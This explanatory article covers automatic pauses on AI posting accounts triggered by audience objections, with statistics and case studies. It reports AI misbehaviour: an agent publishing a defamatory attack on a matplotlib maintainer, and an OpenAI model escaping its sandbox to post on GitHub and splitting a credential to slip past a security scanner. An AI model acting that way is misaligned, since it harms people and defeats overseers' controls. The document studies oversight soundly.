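# Automatic pausing of AI posting when the audience reacts badly

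## What an automatic pause on AI posting is

An automatic pause on AI posting is a safeguard for accounts where software publishes posts without a person approving each one. A monitoring program counts the audience's objections, compares the count with the account's usual number, and stops further posts when the increase is too large to be explained by chance. The pause takes effect without a human decision, and a person can reverse it. A milder version alerts an administrator but lets the account keep posting.

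People who object to a post on a social network can usually reply to it, vote it down, report it to moderators, or block the account. Customer-service chats often have a "not helpful" button that serves a similar purpose. Each of these is a negative engagement signal, a measurable sign that the audience objects to what the account published.

An AI agent runs the account. It is a program built around a language model that can operate other software as well as produce text. Its routine can be very short. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the instructions for an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent fetches the 25 newest posts, picks three, comments on them, upvotes posts, and follows accounts it has upvoted several times, all without waiting for a person. In *I Accidentally Built a Spam Bot*, Siddique describes a cruder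 design on the same site, a loop that chose a topic, had a language model write a post, published it, and waited four hours.

In commercial products, human approval is often a setting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, asks for approval of its actions by default, but can run in the background without approval when an event such as a database change triggers it.

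### Who can stop the account

Three parties can stop such an agent. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the account, can switch the program off. The platform that hosts the account can suspend it. The model developer, which trained the underlying language model, can withdraw access to the model or build in conditions under which it stops responding. One company may hold all three roles, as xAI did when it halted its Grok chatbot's replies on X in July 2025, but the three parties are usually unconnected.

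The three stops differ in reach, as an episode on Wikipedia in March 2026 shows. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude began writing encyclopedia articles, and volunteers who review new pages recognised the text as machine-made. One editor posted a string of characters that sets off safety features in Claude-based systems, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Days later the agent was answering questions on its own talk page, which blocked accounts can normally still edit, and a second use of the string had no effect. An editor who searched the program's public code history found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. After Wikipedia closed the talk page too, the agent published its complaints on a blog and on Moltbook, where Wikipedia's block did not apply.

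Wikipedia's bot policy, which predates agents of this kind, holds operators responsible for everything their bot accounts do, including repairing any damage. It also suggests giving other contributors a way to switch a bot off, such as a page the bot checks before it acts. This lets the audience stop the bot, but a person still has to decide to do so.

Many operators may have coarser controls than this. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four autonomous agents, including Breeze. On some business products, the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Their index draws on public documents and correspondence with companies, so undocumented stop controls may well exist.

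A stop button also solves only part of the problem. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. The figure is approximate, because two language models did the first round of coding and disagreed about the stop in a fifth of cases, and it covers all kinds of AI, including driving systems. Where a stop had been possible, physical harms mostly continued for lack of the technical means to stop the system. For harms of information, the category closest to a bad post, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional, in that nobody had the authority to stop the system. An automatic pause solves part of this problem for the operator, who decides in advance what evidence is enough and lets the program act on it.

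### The monitoring loop

The loop starts when a post goes live. The monitoring program divides the number of negative reactions by the number of people who saw the post, because a post with a million views will collect more abuse than one with a thousand, whatever it contains. It then compares this complaint rate with the baseline, which is the account's usual rate.

BrandBastion, a company that monitors comments for brands, compares the comment activity on each post with what that particular post would ordinarily attract, according to its *How to configure post-risk alerts and how they work*. A political announcement and a holiday greeting therefore have different baselines. A spike is a rise above the baseline that would rarely happen by chance. The threshold is the level at which the system responds, and choosing that level is a separate statistical problem.

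The system then applies a rule. Siddique's program checks its rule before the agent writes anything, and refuses to post if the account's karma, its running score from other users' votes, is below zero and still falling. Siddique calls this a circuit breaker, an engineering term for such a cut-off. Because the threshold is fixed at zero rather than set against a baseline, the rule is simple to write but doesn't account for how many people saw the posts. BrandBastion's product instead sends staff an explanation of the unusual pattern, a risk score and a sample of the comments, and leaves the decision to them without stopping anything itself.

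Someone then has to read the posts and replies and decide whether the content was at fault. In a well-run organisation, the alert follows an escalation path, a sequence of people and deadlines that ends with a decision. The operator then either lets posting resume, perhaps under tighter limits, or retires the agent. Siddique's agent had a karma of −16 when its operator let it continue with replies only and barred it from promoting anything. Four days under these limits raised its karma to −10.

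The investigation is easy to neglect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of specialists at workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. They were discussing deployed AI in general, not posting agents, but they named gaps at the same two points of the loop. They lacked settled baselines and thresholds for deviation, and they were unsure what anyone should do after a monitor found an anomaly.

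### How it differs from filters and action monitoring

A related safeguard is the pre-publication filter, which inspects the draft. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) gives an example in which a language model acts as a strict moderator. The model receives a community's description and a post's title and text, assesses the post for relevance, quality, safety and spam, and answers yes or no with a short explanation. A filter can keep a bad post from ever appearing, whereas an automatic pause is triggered only after the audience has reacted to one.

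Action monitoring tracks how often an agent posts, which tools it uses, and whether its behaviour over weeks fits its stated purpose. The second stage in *Moderation by Interrogation* is an example, since it searches a user's whole posting history for signs of a hidden agenda. Another is a rule on Moltbook, which sometimes requires an account to solve a disguised arithmetic problem and suspends it after ten failures. That suspension is automatic, but it doesn't depend on the audience's reaction, so an agent could be suspended even if everybody liked its posts.

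Both safeguards check for faults that somebody anticipated. The audience knows things the designers did not. A passenger knows that the bus did not come, and a person the agent quotes knows whether the quotation is real. Siddique's first program ran without errors, but other users found its posts tiresome, and only the votes showed this. Rao and colleagues point out that testing before release has a similar limitation, because it mostly takes place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use.

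An audience-triggered pause cannot prevent the first harmful post, because someone must see a post before they can react to it. It can prevent later ones only if readers object in a form that the program counts, and often they don't. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's view that people ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. They also cite earlier work on people who stay silent because reporting is a burden or because they do not know they can. A low count of objections may mean that the content was fine, that few people saw it, or that the readers it harmed did not recognise the harm.

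### False alarms, missed incidents and delay

In a hypothetical example, a city bus company lets an AI agent post service notices and answer passengers. The agent's posts normally draw about 2 objections per 10,000 views, and the company has set the threshold for an automatic pause at 10 per 10,000.

On Monday, a public holiday, the agent wrongly announces at 7:00 that buses are following the weekday timetable. People wait at stops, then complain, and at 7:50 the rate passes 10 and posting stops. The detection delay, the time from the first harmful post to the pause, is fifty minutes. By then, the agent has already posted replies that repeat the error.

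On Tuesday the agent announces a fare rise. The notice is accurate and civil, but the rate climbs to 15 and posting stops again. This is a false alarm, because passengers were angry about the fare and nothing in the content called for a pause.

On Wednesday the agent tells a wheelchair user that a stop has step-free access when it doesn't. Only that person has read the reply, and they complain by telephone, so the rate on the network doesn't change. This is a missed incident, and arguably the worst of the week.

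Lowering the threshold to 6 would have caught Monday's error sooner, but it would also stop the account for milder complaints than Tuesday's. It would not have paused the account on Wednesday, because a small audience produces a small count however serious the mistake. This kind of pause therefore suits broadcast posts better than private replies.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the agent posts. Siddique's original agent published once every four hours, so a fifty-minute delay would probably have let no further post through. Wikipedia's bot policy gives a customary limit of twenty edits a minute for bots without special permission, and a bot running at that rate would make a thousand edits in fifty minutes. Under the same policy, operators should run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits. When audience reaction is the only sign that something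 is wrong, limiting an agent's posting speed may help as much as improving the threshold that triggers the pause.

### What evidence exists

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation of an engagement-triggered pause on a live AI agent, or any figures from real accounts on how many harmful posts such a pause catches, how often it stops an account needlessly, or how long it takes.

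The existing evidence can help in designing an automatic pause, but none of it comes from measuring one. Incident records such as those behind Perez's count show who stopped a system and how, though they include only what someone reported publicly. Email providers have for years restricted senders whose messages draw too many complaints, so they offer examples of real thresholds, although most of those senders are not AI agents. Research on alarms in other fields examines how people respond when warnings are often wrong.

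Descriptions of working systems are more directly relevant but provide weaker evidence. Siddique's is one operator's account of one agent, and the voters on Moltbook were presumably mostly other agents. BrandBastion's is a vendor's help page and gives no error rates. *Towards a Humanized Social-Media Ecosystem* (2025) proposes a timed account pause in response to a surge of hostile replies, but for a human user under attack. That pause is meant to protect the poster from the audience, while a pause on an AI agent is meant to do the reverse.

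The closest thing to a controlled test is a simulation. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had AI marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated users over 15 rounds, under advertising rules that included a ban on deceptive claims. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to marketing, to represent agents that turn out badly by accident. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the reported agent. The well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the others because the badly trained ones filed false reports against their competitors.

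Checking the reports made removals better at separating rule-breakers from the rest. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, the simplest version scored 1.33. Having a small language model verify each report raised the score to 1.89, and giving less weight to agents with a record of false reports raised it to 2.76. This is fair evidence that a pause triggered by unverified complaints invites abuse when the complainants have something to gain. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary readers, because the reports came from commercial rivals. The simulated users, who were the actual audience, could vote for posts but not report them.

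## Cases in which an AI account was stopped, and how long it took

In every case below, a person decided to stop the AI account, and in three of them the decision came hours or days after the public began to object. The best-known early example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon steered it into posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Four later cases are documented well enough to reconstruct at least in part. Times for Grok are Pacific, three hours behind the US east coast.

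| Case | First bad post | First public objection | Who acted, and when | What stayed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Between about 11 PM on 7 July and the next morning, by xAI's account | 8 July, hour unknown | xAI staff began investigating on the morning of 8 July and switched off the chatbot's replies at about 3:13 PM | xAI's other services, and the account's own announcements |
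| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | 11 February | By 12 February | The operator asked the agent for a more professional tone, then shut it down after about six days | The attack, even after the agent had apologised |
| Meta's AI profiles, January 2025 | Unclear; the profiles dated from September 2023 | The week of the removal | Meta removed the profiles in the week of the outcry | Other chatbots, such as those that creators train to answer followers |
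| OpenAI's GitHub submission, 2026 | Date unpublished | None known | OpenAI closed the submission "quickly" and paused internal access to the model | The method, which six later contest entries used |

### How delay turns into exposure

The harm from a slow response depends partly on how many people see the posts in the meantime. The time before a stop has three parts. Reaction time runs from the first harmful post until readers begin to object. The counting window is the period over which the monitor collects objections before it can tell a spike from ordinary grumbling. Together these make up the detection delay when the system only sends an alert. Decision time then runs from the alert until somebody halts the account. If the harmful posts draw a steady number of views per hour, the exposure is:

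views before the stop = views per hour × (reaction time + counting window + decision time)

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI agent starts insulting customers in posts that together draw 40,000 views an hour. Readers begin to object after 15 minutes, and the monitor counts objections for another 30 minutes before it sends an alert. A manager responds three hours later and stops the agent, which by then has been insulting customers for 3.75 hours and drawn 150,000 views. An automatic pause would remove the three-hour wait and stop the agent after 45 minutes and 30,000 views. Keeping the manager and halving the counting window instead would only reduce the total to 140,000 views.

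Better statistics would do little for the retailer while its alerts sat unread. They help much more when the pause is automatic, as in the bus company example, because the only delays left are the time the audience takes to react and the time it takes to count the reactions.

A steady rate of views is a simplification. Views per hour can rise, because an agent that keeps posting adds new harmful posts to the old ones and an outcry brings in new readers. If they rise from zero at a constant pace, total views grow with the square of the delay, and the automatic pause in the example would cut exposure to a twenty-fifth of its former size instead of a fifth. However, most posts get fewer views as they age, which reduces the benefit of pausing early. The formula also leaves out views after the pause, when people can still read any posts that haven't been deleted.

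### Grok on X

X users tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a post to get an answer, and it often replies publicly in under 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Its output therefore depends on how many people tag it and what they ask.

At about 11 PM on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code that feeds Grok its instructions. This accidentally added a set of old instructions, according to a later statement by xAI (2025). They included a line describing Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. In threads that already contained hate speech, Grok joined in. On 8 July it praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and adopted the name "MechaHitler".

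It isn't certain when the bad posts began. xAI traces them to the change of 7 July, but Czopek connects them with an edit from the preceding holiday weekend, when xAI had also instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that edit contributed, the first bad post may be older than xAI's account implies.

xAI says its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. They switched @grok off at about 3:13 PM. The company puts the life of the faulty update at 16 hours, which is almost exactly the interval between its release and the switch-off. So it seems that nobody withdrew the update during the investigation, and Grok went on answering the public with the bad instructions in place. Even if staff noticed the problem only at noon, more than three hours passed before the stop, or about a fifth of the total. If they noticed at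 8 AM, the share was about 45%.

Those hours probably produced more than their share of the views, because most Americans are asleep for much of the night after 11 PM in California. xAI also gives "increased abusive usage" as its reason for the switch-off, which suggests that people were deliberately provoking the chatbot by then. Neither xAI nor X seems to have published the number of views, so how they were spread over time remains a guess.

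Accounts differ on what xAI switched off. xAI said it disabled @grok's functionality on X and left every other service that uses its models running. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that engineers stopped the text replies but left Grok able to produce images. The account also posted text after the stated stop. According to Czopek's chronology, it announced at about 4 PM that xAI was working to remove the inappropriate posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted the announcement about two hours later.

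The most likely explanation that fits all these reports is that xAI switched off the automatic text answers, staff wrote the announcement themselves, and image requests still worked for a time. If so, the pause was only partial. The evidence for the announcement is good, but CryptoRank is the only source for the claim about images.

An audience signal would probably have fired on the morning of 8 July, some hours before the switch-off. xAI says feedback from X users is a significant help in monitoring Grok, alongside the work of its technical staff. Earlier, in February 2025, Grok had been following an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said the company reversed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

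An audience monitor would also have filled a gap in xAI's internal checks. After Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" into unrelated answers in May, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing Grok's instructions without review. But the July fault got through in an update to other code. xAI then deleted the faulty lines, reran the threads that had triggered the bad replies, and added more monitoring.

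The signal might not have fired quickly. Grok answers people one at a time, and some of those who received hateful replies had asked for them. Most of its other replies that day were presumably ordinary, so an average across the whole account could have hidden the problem for hours. A monitor that tracked the worst threads separately would have had a better chance of catching it sooner.

Grok's X account went offline again later in 2025, possibly because of an automatic stop triggered by its audience. NBC News' *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline* reported explanations generated by the chatbot, including that X could have suspended the account automatically after many users flagged its answers as incorrect. X did not immediately respond to NBC's request for comment. Grok's explanations are not reliable evidence. One it generated on 8 July attributed its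 posts to an earlier version of the model, but xAI later found that the model was not the cause.

### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Grok's operator was a company with technical staff on hand. MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that wrote software, had one anonymous operator who gave it little attention.

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. They require a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code. In February 2026, one of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed a submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog, attributing his decision to prejudice and insecurity and presenting invented details as fact. Shambaugh replied the next day on The Shamblog with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

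He later reconstructed a timeline from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. In another post on The Shamblog, he reported that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, continued for another 51 hours, and was still submitting code and blogging the following week.

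The operator came forward about six days after the attack, in a statement that the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints with Shambaugh's commentary. By the operator's account, scheduled reminders prompted the agent to find projects, submit code and answer comments. It kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages. When it did report a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

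After the attack, the agent told the operator that people were reacting badly. The operator replied, "you should act more professional", and left it running. The operator could have stopped the agent within seconds, so nearly all of the delay was the time the operator took to decide. Shambaugh suspects that the operator had become too interested in the experiment to end it.

Nobody else was in a good position to stop the agent. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent did. OpenClaw, the free software that ran it, was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no central party could shut down the agents running there. According to readers' comments on Shambaugh's blog, people filled the agent's GitHub pages with the same string that a Wikipedia editor used a month later against a Claude-based agent.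 This didn't end MJ Rathbun's activity, perhaps because the operator could use other companies' models. GitHub could presumably have suspended the account, but Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete it, to preserve a public record.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported that the operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, leaving its internals unrecoverable. Shambaugh had wanted the history of the file that defined the agent's personality, which contained lines such as "Don't stand down". The agent was allowed to edit this file, so the history might have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote those lines.

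Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. An operator who had ordered the attack would probably not have stopped it in response to an alert that readers were complaining.

An automatic pause would probably have halted the agent within a day, though this too is an inference, and it assumes that the monitor covered the sites where people reacted. The attack appeared on the agent's blog, but much of the reaction was on GitHub, the discussion site Hacker News and Shambaugh's own blog. Opinion was also divided, with roughly a quarter of commenters taking the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The pause would also have had to take effect without the operator's approval,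 because the operator had already seen the complaints and let the agent continue.

Even a fast pause would have had mixed effects. It might have prevented a second post that day, which listed "Fight back" among the lessons of the dispute. But the agent made no further attacks, and it published an apology within the 59 hours. A pause would have blocked that apology and left the original attack online. Shambaugh needed someone to take it down, which the operator did not do even after the apology.

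### Meta's AI profiles

In January 2025, Meta removed AI characters that it had launched on Facebook and Instagram in September 2023. For most of that time, they had hardly any audience to object to them. Their profiles were labelled "AI managed by Meta". Users could chat with characters such as a retired textile businessman and a dating coach, and the Instagram profiles also carried AI-generated posts.

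According to Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*, Meta had apparently not updated the profiles for several months, and few people noticed them until the Financial Times interviewed a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, who described a future in which AI characters would have accounts much as people do. Readers found the existing characters and ridiculed them. The angriest reaction was to "Liv", whose profile described a Black queer mother. Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, published screenshots of a chat in which Liv attributed its creation to a "predominantly white team".

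Users also found that they could not block the profiles. Meta said it had identified the bug responsible and was removing the accounts to fix it. Deleting accounts is a drastic fix for a blocking bug, so the ridicule presumably also influenced the decision. A spokesperson added that humans had managed the accounts. The chats were automated, but people may have been involved in the posts, which makes this a weaker example of an unsupervised agent than Grok or MJ Rathbun.

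The removal came about sixteen months after the launch, but total exposure before the interview may have been small because views per hour were apparently low for much of that time. Once the interview appeared, views per hour jumped and Meta acted within days.

This suggests that a monitor of audience reactions would probably not have triggered a pause before the interview, because so few people were looking at the profiles. Afterwards it might have triggered one a few days before Meta acted, but even that is doubtful. Critics published screenshots of their chats, and a monitor attached to the profiles might have missed the reaction to those. A monitor that relied on blocks would have recorded none at the height of the outcry. Pausing posts would have achieved little anyway, because the profiles had been idle for months and the new embarrassments came from the chats, which would have continued.

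### OpenAI's unauthorised GitHub submission

Readers of OpenAI's unauthorised post had no reason to complain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tests of an unreleased model designed to work alone for long periods. One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The unreleased model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step.

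OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment designed to block outside access. The model took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

OpenAI closed the submission "quickly" but has not published the times. Several entrants saw it before it closed. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

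Calculating exposure is of little use here, because the harm did not grow in proportion to the views. One competent reader was enough to spread the method. Closing the submission could not make it secret again, so an operator worried about this kind of leak needs to prevent the first post.

A monitor that counts negative audience signals would almost certainly have missed this incident. The other entrants adopted the technique and credited its source, which suggests the count would have stayed near zero. The fault was the lack of permission, and a reader on GitHub had no way of knowing about the instruction to use Slack.

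OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to get it past the scanner and reassembled it later. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

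OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI was assessing its own system and did not publish the rates. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

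## What negative replies, reports and blocks measure

An automatic pause responds to what readers do, but readers complain, block and report for many reasons, some unrelated to the post. The table lists the common signals, with rough estimates of how soon each arrives on a busy public account.

| Signal | What the reader does | How soon it arrives | Who can see it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
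| Hostile reply | Writes an answer under the post | Minutes | Anyone, if the post is public | Anger at a third party, quarrels between readers, spam |
| High ratio of replies to likes | Replies without liking the post | Minutes to hours | Anyone, if the counts are public | A post that asks a question or attracts requests for help |
| User report | Picks a reason from a menu and sends the post to moderators | Minutes | The platform | Disagreement, or dislike of the account |
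| Block | Cuts off contact with the account | Minutes to days | The platform, and on Bluesky any competent programmer | Shared blocklists, or dislike of AI |
| Mute | Hides the account from their own view | Minutes to days | Sometimes the platform, sometimes nobody else | Boredom, or too many posts |
| "Not helpful" rating | Presses a button under an answer | Seconds | Whoever runs the chat service | A correct answer that the reader didn't want |
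| Removal by a moderator | Often nothing, though a report may prompt it | Seconds to days | The operator, who finds the post gone | Automatic filters, or rules about topic and format |

### What an operator can see

Reports go to the platform, and an operator may hear of them only when the platform imposes a penalty. A monitor therefore depends mainly on public replies and likes. The ratio of replies to likes is easy to calculate because nobody has to read the replies. It gives some indication of disapproval because agreeing takes one tap, while disagreeing usually takes a sentence. But if the bus company's agent asks which stops need shelters, it will get hundreds of replies and few likes without annoying anyone. The ratio is also unreliable at small counts, since three replies and one like give the same figure as 3,000 and 1,000.

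Blocks are usually private too, but they are public on Bluesky, a social network that runs on many independent servers, because every server needs the record of a block to enforce it (Bluesky, 2023). The app doesn't show users who has blocked them, but a programmer can collect the records. A mute affects only what one person sees, so it can stay inside that person's app.

Public blocks are numerous, and a monitor can count them. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026) mapped blocking among 34 million Bluesky users and found several orders of magnitude more blocks than official takedowns. However, a block comes without an explanation. Even organised blocking often lacks one. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) studied Mastodon, a network of separately run communities, and found that only 169 of the 364 communities that published their blocklists gave reasons.

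Moderator removals are a weaker measure of audience reaction than they seem. Of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed, 96.3% came down before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today's summary of a report on hate speech in the European Union. Reddit counted about 154 million removed posts and comments in the second half of 2025, but that total includes items deleted by the people who posted them.

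Changes to a platform's interface also affect the counts. In November 2025, Bluesky added a menu option for reporting unlabelled adult content, which drew about 83,000 reports in six weeks, according to its transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). A month earlier, Bluesky had begun moving toxic replies behind an extra click, and daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. After a change like this, an operator or platform needs to recalculate the baseline, because the old one describes readers who saw different content and had different reporting options.

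### Deciding that a reply is hostile

A program has to identify hostile replies before it can count them. The simplest method is to search for words such as "liar" or "disgrace". A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled, gives each new reply a score, and counts it as hostile if the score passes a chosen cut-off. A language model can also classify replies by following written instructions.

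Sentiment detection classifies the mood of a text as positive or negative, and toxicity detection detects insults, threats and slurs. Stance detection classifies the writer as for or against a named target, such as a fare rise. An automatic pause requires a narrower test of whether the reader objects to what the agent wrote.

The bus company's replies show how easily the two come apart:

- **Sarcasm.** A passenger stranded by the wrong timetable writes, "Brilliant, thanks for the heads-up." A sentiment classifier may count this as praise.
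- **Quotation.** A passenger repeats another reader's slur in order to condemn it. A toxicity classifier may count the passenger's reply as abuse.
- **Anger at a third party.** "This council is a disgrace" is hostile, but the agent only announced the council's decision.
- **Polite correction.** "The 14 doesn't run on public holidays" contains no anger at all. It is probably the most useful reply of the day, and neither a sentiment nor a toxicity classifier would flag it.

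Giving the classifier the original post and the rest of the thread should help with all four, although it can't show what a sarcastic stranger meant. BrandBastion's alerts use more than keywords and sentiment. They sort unusual comment patterns into types, including scam links, off-topic takeovers, complaints about broken links and calls for a boycott. Sorting is useful because the right response to a wave of scam links is to clean up the comments, whereas a wave of corrections may be a reason to stop the agent.

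Classifier errors also distort the size of a spike. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 replies a day and 20 of them object to its content. The classifier catches 80% of real objections and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. It will flag 16 + 49 = 65 replies as hostile, about three quarters of them by mistake. On a bad day, when 200 of the 1,000 replies are real objections, it will flag 160 + 40 = 200. Real objections have risen tenfold, but the reported number has only about tripled.

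If the operator knows both error rates, it can undo the distortion:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

On the ordinary day this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct 2%.

The error rates change with the event. When the company announces a fare rise, angry replies about the fare might push the false-flag rate from 5% to 20%. With the usual 20 real objections, the monitor then reports 16 + 196 = 212 hostile replies, more than on the bad day. If passengers respond to a real mistake mostly with sarcasm, the catch rate might fall to 30%, and with 200 real objections the monitor reports only 60 + 40 = 100. The operator can't tell from a general benchmark's accuracy figure how large these shifts will be on its account. It would do better to label a few hundred replies to its own posts by hand, including some from a past outcry,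 and measure both rates on those.

Bluesky's own practice suggests caution about automating such judgements. In 2025, its moderators applied all of the roughly 295,000 "rude" labels by hand, along with every label for intolerance and threats, while software applied about 99% of the labels for adult content. Bluesky does use software to identify and hide toxic replies, but readers can still open them, partly in case the software is wrong. Its report gives no error rate for this detector.

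Human judgements of hostility can be disputed too. The chat platform Discord (2026) reversed 17% of the hateful conduct decisions that users appealed, compared with 6% for harassment. These percentages cover only appealed decisions, so they don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong overall.

### What share of user reports platforms uphold

The number of reports is probably a poor estimate of the number of bad posts, because published figures suggest that platforms reject many reports. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows about 22.1 million in-app reports in the second half of 2025 and about 6.9 million enforcement actions in response, or 31%. This ratio only approximates the share of reports upheld. It varies widely by category, from about 51% for sexual content and 37% for hate speech to 14% for harassment and 0.7% for false information.

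In the same report, the column headed "% of the Total Reports Enforced" gives each category's share of all enforcement actions, such as 61.8% for sexual content. It is easy to misread as the percentage of each category's reports that were upheld.

Even the 31% isn't strictly an uphold rate, because several people can report the same post and a single action then resolves all their reports. In Europe, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, but they concerned only 30,128 separate items. If Snap's reports overlapped to the same extent, and each enforcement dealt with one item, Snap acted on nearly 60% of the items people reported. Bluesky's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes software that lets a moderator close every report on the same subject with one decision, so the way a platform keeps its records can also change the ratio.

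Other platforms' figures are hard to compare with Snap's. Jodel's *July 2025 - December 2025* (2026) lists 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence on its social app in Saudi Arabia and 475,876 enforcements, a ratio of about 70%. It excludes actions by automated models and covers only one country, so the difference from Snap may be due as much to how the data were recorded as to how accurate users' reports were. Bluesky's takedown figures aren't linked to reports.

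Discord used to publish a comparable rate. In the second half of 2020, it acted on nearly 26% of user reports and on 15% of those about harassment, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Nearly 26% of Discord user reports in back half of 2020*. In its 2026 report, Discord counts reports and accounts separately and warns that one incident may generate many reports.

A report that leads to no action wasn't necessarily mistaken, either. X (2025) lists several reasons for taking no action on reports in India, including that the author has already deleted the post, that the report doesn't identify it, or that the post broke no rule. The last reason matters most for AI agents, because a post can be wrong without breaking a platform's rules. Discord received 477,909 reports of misinformation between March 2025 and March 2026 and took action on six accounts. Some of those reports were surely unfounded,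 but it is hard to believe that nearly all were. Passengers would be right to object to the bus agent's wrong timetable, but the platform would probably leave the post up.

The operator can check complaints about accuracy against the timetable, so it shouldn't discount them just because platforms seldom uphold them. Complaints about rudeness deserve a little more scepticism. Bluesky placed about 1.86 million of its 1.99 million harassment reports in a catch-all category, partly because it had to convert older reports to a new system. It describes much of this material as unkind behaviour in a grey area that falls short of hate speech or targeted abuse.

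Platforms can decide on reports quickly enough for an automatic pause to use those decisions. Snap's median time to act on a report was about one minute, and TikTok reviewed 88.7% of flagged content within 24 hours. A platform that ran its own automatic pause could therefore wait for some verified reports before stopping an account, but an operator without access to the reports couldn't.

### Attie and objections to AI itself

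Bluesky announced Attie, an AI assistant that builds custom feeds from plain-language requests, at a conference on 28 March 2026. About 125,000 users soon blocked its account, according to TechCrunch's report as relayed by ITC, a Ukrainian technology site. Most of them had probably never used Attie. Only the US vice-president, JD Vance, had more blocks, with about 180,000. By 31 March Attie's count had reached 142,695, compared with 2,259 followers, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*.

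Attie's posts probably did not cause the blocks. The assistant was open only to conference attendees and people on a waiting list, and Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) argues that most of those who blocked it had never seen a post from it. Bluesky users can subscribe to shared blocklists, and when a list's maintainer adds an account, every subscriber blocks it. Within hours, Attie appeared on lists with names such as "AI Slop Blocklist". Applied Humanism suggests that perhaps a dozen such additions produced the total.

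That last step is speculative. The essay doesn't say how many of the blocks came through lists, and many people may have heard the news and blocked Attie themselves. It also contrasts Attie's blocks with Vance's, which it treats as individual decisions, but Vance could appear on shared lists too. The argument that people were rejecting a category of product is stronger, because it holds whether they blocked Attie directly or through a list. Bluesky seems to have accepted this reading in its reply to the criticism. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *New Bluesky AI only slightly less unpopular than JD Vance*, the company said it wanted to give people more control rather than generate content, and promised to look into ways to respect the preferences of people who had blocked Attie.

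An automatic pause would have been a poor response, because stopping Attie's posts would not have addressed an objection to Attie's existence. Bluesky could still use the blocks to help decide whether to offer the product and how to let people avoid it, but those are decisions for managers, who don't need to make them within minutes.

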